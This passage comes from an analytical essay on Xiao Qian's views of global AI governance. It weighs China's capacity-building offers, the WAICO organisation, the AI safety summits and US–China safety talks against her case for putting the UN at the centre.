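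Well-trained people may also leave. The Panel warns that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing talent, and the free movement of talent that Xiao wants would make leaving easier. It would therefore undermine her demand for skills unless trained people have the resources to do their work in their own countries. Xi also promised AI application centres with six regional organisations, including the African Union, and access to a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Early warnings can save lives, but he did not specify an amount of computing power for any of these offers.

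### Dependence on Chinese technology

Critics fear that this kind of help will tie countries to Chinese suppliers. Officials train on one company's tools, a ministry builds its services on them, and after a few years switching costs more than staying. The Panel says more generally that countries that rely on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Chatham House says many countries face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

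The best reply on China's side is that open weights leave users freer than the American alternative, because a country keeps a model it has downloaded but can be cut off from one that runs on a company's servers. However, a downloaded model soon falls behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a closed model first reached an open model's score. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November 2026 and 93 days a month later, because time had passed. A country that wants to keep up needs Chinese companies to continue publishing their models, which nothing obliges them to do.

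Dependence on hardware and cloud services is harder to escape, and open weights do not reduce it. Cai and Guan recommend that cooperation agreements include clauses against lock-in, so at least some Chinese scholars take the danger seriously. Chatham House suggests that countries pool computing resources and expertise, and mentions a Brazilian plan that supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners.

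Xiao's proposal for joint American and Chinese capacity building would also reduce the danger, because a government with two suppliers can bargain. Rivalry between the two countries makes such cooperation unlikely soon. A UN fund would be another safeguard, and the Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI. UN funding would also fit her case for the UN better than training places offered by China alone. The two approaches can be combined, as they were when the UN Secretariat co-hosted China's first workshop in Shanghai in 2024.

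### Differences within the Global South

Another objection is that the countries of "the Global South" don't share a single interest. Cai and Guan divide them into four groups. Most African Union members put development first, while the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN try to balance competing sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want autonomy in technology and regulation. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work within frameworks from UNESCO or regional bodies. A few training places could matter a great deal to Fiji, but India needs them far less.

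Alliances divide these countries further. India and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, an American-led framework on AI supply chains, while Pakistan and Kazakhstan have joined WAICO, as Ng and Chan report. ASEAN has members in both groups, since Vietnam and Brunei joined WAICO in July.

The 143 co-sponsors of the 2024 resolution showed that countries can still want the same help even if they want different rules. Cai and Guan expect loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. Such coalitions may be enough for capacity building, but they do not amount to a common position on how to govern AI. Giving developing countries more say will therefore bring in many different positions, some of them opposed to China's. This is a point in favour of Xiao's preference for the UN, where each state speaks for itself.

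### China's claim to be a fellow developing country

In 2024 Xiao called China the world's largest developing country and grouped it with other developing countries as a follower in AI. Calling China a follower is now out of date. Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap also varies by skill, and Barry found a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

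China is still well behind the United States in money and computing power. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. These figures, which Cai and Guan take from Stanford's AI Index, exclude state funding. Xiao's 2024 account of China's shortages is therefore still partly right. But China produced more than twice as many notable models in 2025 as all other countries except the United States combined, so it has little in common with countries that produce none.

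Chinese officials continue to stress what China has in common with developing countries. Wang spoke repeatedly of "fellow developing countries" when he announced China's capacity-building plan in September 2024. Some of those countries accept China as one of them. Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, called his country's work with China a model of South-South cooperation, according to China Daily. China's average income is still well below that of rich countries, and its companies know how to build good models without the best chips. That knowledge may be more useful to Zambia than advice from companies in California.

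Even so, China is on the side of the AI divide that can shape the technology. It supplies models and infrastructure to other developing countries, and suppliers and customers have different interests in prices, data and the right to leave. Xiao came close to acknowledging this in April 2025, when she called the United States and China "two major powers in AI technology and capability" with a duty to help others. That description fits China's position in 2026 better than "follower" does. Other developing countries can ask Beijing what they would ask any large supplier, starting with how much computing power comes with the training and what it would cost them to switch.

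## How she judges the UN, the AI summits, WAICO and US–China talks

Xiao has written about most of the forums where governments discuss AI, but she judges only some of them. WAICO is the hardest case for anyone who wants the UN at the centre, and in the articles below she mentions it without judging it.

| Forum | What Xiao writes | When | Verdict or mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | China and the United States should promote governance under it and explore an authoritative body | April and November 2025 | In favour |
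| Safety summits and national safety institutes | Safety does not belong to a club of developed countries; safety policy helped hold the Western alliance together | July 2024 and March 2026 | Critical |
| WAIC | One of the world's most important platforms for AI governance | July 2026 | In favour |
| WAICO | A topic for the Shanghai conference; some in Washington see it as a reply to Pax Silica | July and August 2026 | Mention only |
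| US–China talks | The two countries should start with narrow, practical safety measures | March to August 2026 | In favour |

### The UN and an "authoritative organization"

In April 2025 Xiao said her proposed organisation should regulate behaviour and protect "actors", but she didn't specify whether these were states, companies or people. She repeated the idea that November in a comment on another scholar's ranking of military AI risks. By then, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025), she was calling it a "mechanism", a looser word that could cover anything from a treaty body to a hotline.

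The November article also suggests where the idea comes from. In it she explains the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. States that fear each other arm for protection, which makes them fear each other more. The first element, in her summary, is a world without "authoritative institutions to regulate state behavior or ensure protection". She proposes almost exactly what that world lacks. Her proposal may have so little detail because it is easier to name what is missing from the international system than to design it.

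An institution that could end a security dilemma over AI would be very hard to design. It would have to convince China and the United States that each could slow down without the other pulling ahead. The UN Panel and Dialogue have no power to do this. They also cannot take up military AI, the subject of her November article.

Xiao's precedent for US–China cooperation at the UN is weaker than she made it sound. In April she wrote that the two countries had "sponsored joint resolutions on AI" at the General Assembly in 2024. But the United States led a resolution on trustworthy AI in March, and China led a separate one on capacity building in July. Her November wording, that each country "cosponsored resolutions", is closer to what happened. Both resolutions passed without a vote, which shows that each government could live with the other's proposal, but not that they could negotiate rules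 together.

Still, the American resolution supports her position more than she acknowledges. Its title links trustworthy AI to sustainable development, so in early 2024 the Biden administration was also willing to address safety and development in one document. But the United States has since voted against appointing the Panel's members.

### The safety summits and the "club"

In 2024, Xiao objected that safety did not belong to a club of developed countries. She cited the British and South Korean summits, an American executive order, and the new safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada. These government institutes test advanced models and study their risks.

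In March 2026, she gave a more political account in *Munich in the Age of AI* (Xiao, 2026). She argued that the Biden administration had used AI safety to bind Europe to the United States during US competition with China, through summits, linked safety institutes and coordinated export controls. She called AI security "a form of institutional glue". In 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "Safety" from the name of its own. The American institute also became responsible for preventing what Washington called "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation overseas. Xiao saw these changes as a shift in concern from technical hazards to national security.

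Xiao describes fairly how the institutes changed, but her account of how the summits began is one-sided. She leaves out that China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, and an alliance project would hardly have needed China's signature. The institutes also had real technical work to do. Xiao mentions their cooperation on methods for testing models and classifying risks, which are useful to any government, whatever the motives of the countries that developed them.

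Her dislike of blocs predates her interest in the summits. In 2024 she wrote a review, about world order rather than AI, of the Munich Security Report, an annual publication tied to a large security conference in Germany. According to China Policy's *PRC expert on the Munich Security Report 2024*, she compared the report to a doctor who can diagnose an illness but not treat it, and blamed its "bloc mentality" and its habit of separating "like-minded states" from everyone else. According to China Policy's *Munich Security Report 2025 less criticism than before* (2025), she liked the next year's report better and called its analysis sober and profound. China Policy links the milder overall Chinese reception to Beijing's wish for better relations with the EU.

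Later summits partly addressed her 2024 complaint. The United States and Britain did not join the final declaration at Paris in February 2025, according to a headline on the website of Xiao's own Institute of Artificial Intelligence International Governance. India hosted a year later. GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, reported that India favoured the large-scale use of AI in particular sectors over the safety focus of the summits in Britain and South Korea. It would be hard to call that a rich countries' agenda. But the host still chooses the guests and no state has a permanent seat, so her argument for a forum open to all still holds.

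By 2026 her complaint about exclusion was mainly about alliances rather than summits. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) objected that some countries were settling rules through alliances and shutting out many others, including China. She still took part in a meeting outside the UN in February 2026, when she spoke at the third REAIM summit on responsible military AI. There she presented China's views and her center's work on confidence-building measures, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026).

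### Shanghai's conference and the new organisation

Xiao praises WAIC most warmly. In July 2026, shortly before that year's conference opened, she wrote that it had grown from a technology exhibition into one of the world's most important platforms for discussing AI governance. She values it because policymakers talk directly to engineers there, and international organisations talk directly to companies.

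WAIC 2026 drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also attended. But several Chinese ministries and the city of Shanghai founded WAIC, and like the summits it depends on its host. Xiao judges the Western meetings by who controls them but WAIC by how useful it is, and she would have to give Bletchley Park more credit if she judged it by its usefulness too.

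WAICO was only a proposal when she wrote that article, which lists it as one of the topics for the conference. Her other reference to it is in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), which ran in Foreign Policy in August 2026 and on her center's website in September. There she reported that "some U.S. policy circles" saw WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, and worried that this added to a sense of rivalry between institutions. She did not say whether those circles were right. In July she had also hosted a podcast episode whose guests, according to its CISS programme notes, were asked about American views of WAICO as either "a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good".

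WAICO cannot have started as a reply to Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed WAICO that July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Pax Silica may still have given Beijing a reason to finish setting WAICO up.

The two groups also do different things. Pax Silica is about supply chains. In November 2026 ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration covers chips, minerals, energy, ports and data networks. According to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网, it sets out principles and working methods but includes no common list of controlled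 technologies and no binding export limits. China's foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI.

WAICO is meant for cooperation on AI more broadly. Its 29 founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No Western country was among them. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

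WAICO's formal tie to the UN is weak. The agreement makes it an "independent" organisation that "follows the purposes of the UN Charter", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). An organisation can promise this without answering to the UN. Guterres attended the signing, which shows goodwill but creates no legal link.

### Can a UN-centred view make room for WAICO?

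There is a good case that WAICO can complement the UN. The UN's new AI bodies can assess and discuss, but have almost no money for projects. An organisation with its own staff and funds could run training courses and build shared facilities while the UN remained the place for general rules. China presents WAICO in roughly this way. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Guo described China's 2024 UN resolution and its later work on capacity building, then invited more countries to join WAICO as a way to continue that work. Golestan Radwan of the UN Environment Programme was polite but a little more guarded at WAIC, saying that more cooperation was needed but that the UN "also has a lot to contribute", according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*.

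Others see WAICO as a rival to the UN. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), counts it among the parallel institutions that China builds under its own leadership. He thinks it can matter without replacing the UN, because if it trains officials and sets technical standards, its members can carry Chinese approaches into more influential forums. He also argues that within the UN system China prefers government-run processes to those in which companies and civil groups have a strong voice.

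Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS, is more sceptical about WAICO's substance. To her it looks mostly like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may serve China less by writing principles than by opening markets for Chinese AI and giving Beijing a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. That last use would make WAICO a caucus within UN politics rather than a substitute for the UN. She also thinks WAICO could benefit everyone by promoting stricter testing, since some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

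Which reading is right depends on what WAICO does. If it pays for training and leaves general rules to bodies where every state can vote, Xiao could support it without changing her view. If 38 states start writing standards that other countries must adopt to use Chinese systems, WAICO would be doing what she accuses Western alliances of doing. Its stated purpose includes "global governance" as well as cooperation, so it could take the second course. More countries may join, but they would have had no part in designing the organisation. Xiao's principles support this argument, and it is a pity that she has not yet applied them to WAICO.

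### Talks between the two leading AI powers

Xiao is most specific about US–China talks. She was on the Tsinghua team for the Track II dialogue with Brookings, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) describes how the two teams met in third countries twice a year, even when relations were at their worst, invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments. They talked through scenarios such as the use of autonomous weapons, intelligent systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that support battlefield decisions. In five years, they agreed on definitions for 25 terms, but not on how to separate "autonomy" from "intelligence" in a weapon. That is slow progress, but shared definitions could help prevent misunderstandings in a crisis.

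She takes the dangers of frontier AI seriously in her 2026 articles. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published in May just before Donald Trump visited Beijing, Xiao (2026) singled out cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. She also warned that a government might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. A false warning or a rogue cyber tool could then start a conflict that neither side wanted.

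In the August article Xiao organised the agenda around three categories from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio leads:

- Misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors: the two governments could list infrastructure that AI-enabled cyber operations must not touch, and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content work together.
- Malfunctions of advanced systems: they could compare testing methods, report incidents and agree on what developers should check before release.
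- Systemic risks, meaning harm to society at large: they could begin with children's safety, jobs and education.

She calls misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and systemic risks the easiest place to show goodwill, so it isn't quite clear which should come first. The emergency contact points are her most useful proposal because they require so little trust. An official could phone the other side to ask whether an incident was an accident, and the call would be worth making even if the official didn't completely believe the answer.

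Trump and Xi Jinping soon moved in this direction. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That covers much more than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be "involved" may be weaker than requiring human control. The contact points she proposed resemble the September channel, but hotlines are a common idea in diplomacy, so the resemblance is no evidence that she influenced it.

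Neither the May nor the August article mentions the UN. In March she suggested, without naming the UN, that the US and China could notify others of risks through "international multilateral platforms". Her two 2025 articles on US–China relations both appealed to the UN near the end. Xiao doesn't explain the change, so any explanation is an inference.

She may see a division of labour in which the UN deals with development and general rules, and the two powers deal with accidents and crises. In support of this reading, she and Zhu wrote in 2024 that bilateral talks could help build the norms and institutions that global governance needs. She was still citing the UN Panel in July 2026, between the two articles that leave the UN out. Both of those articles were about a meeting or dialogue between two governments, so a paragraph on the General Assembly might have looked like a digression.

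But there are also signs that Xiao has retreated. In *Beyond the AI Race*, a paper from May 2026, she wrote that calls for sweeping cooperation frameworks "may be unrealistic", and recommended small steps like Cold War hotlines. The authoritative body of 2025 would be a sweeping framework. Her retreat is probably only partial. She still seems to want the UN to handle questions that concern every country, but to expect less from it on the risks that the two leading powers create.

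The weakness of this arrangement is that it excludes other countries. A cyber incident between China and the United States could shut down banks in Kenya, and Kenya would have no part in the call. Xiao objected in 2024 to a club of developed countries, but this one would have only two members. Apart from her one remark about notifying others, she has not proposed how the two should answer to the rest.

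### Objections to the UN as the venue

Critics say the UN is too slow. Its Panel writes one summary report a year, and companies can release several generations of models in that time. In 2024 Xiao called for a framework that governments update promptly, but she didn't show how 193 countries could do this. A better answer to the critics is that two governments that distrust each other can be as slow as a large assembly. Xiao doesn't make this argument, but she points out in her August article that China and the United States had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

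Weak enforcement is a more serious problem, and she offers no reply to it. Her own test, set out in July 2026, is whether institutions can carry out declarations, and the UN fails it in AI. She uses the word "authoritative" but never explains where the authority would come from. But the UN's rivals are little better. The San Francisco Declaration has no binding controls either, and Trump and Xi can drop their agreements whenever they like.

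The United States also rejects central control of AI, and no UN rule on frontier models could work well without the country that hosts most of the leading companies. Xiao responds by appealing to responsibility. In May 2026 she asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" about China, and in 2025 she held up the 2024 resolutions as a precedent. Neither gives an American government that dislikes UN oversight a reason to accept it. Her narrower proposals are more persuasive, but this is because they avoid the UN. A contact point, for example, serves American interests and gives no power to an international body.

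That leads to the argument that small groups of capable states must act first. A few companies in two countries build nearly all of the most advanced systems, so their governments can reduce the danger sooner than anyone else. Xiao replied in March 2026 that excluding countries weakens overall risk management. She is right about alliances that leave out China, because anyone can download leading Chinese models, and a safety agreement without Beijing would not cover the companies that make them. But this is a much weaker reason to include 193 states from the start, and her own proposals on frontier safety begin with two states.
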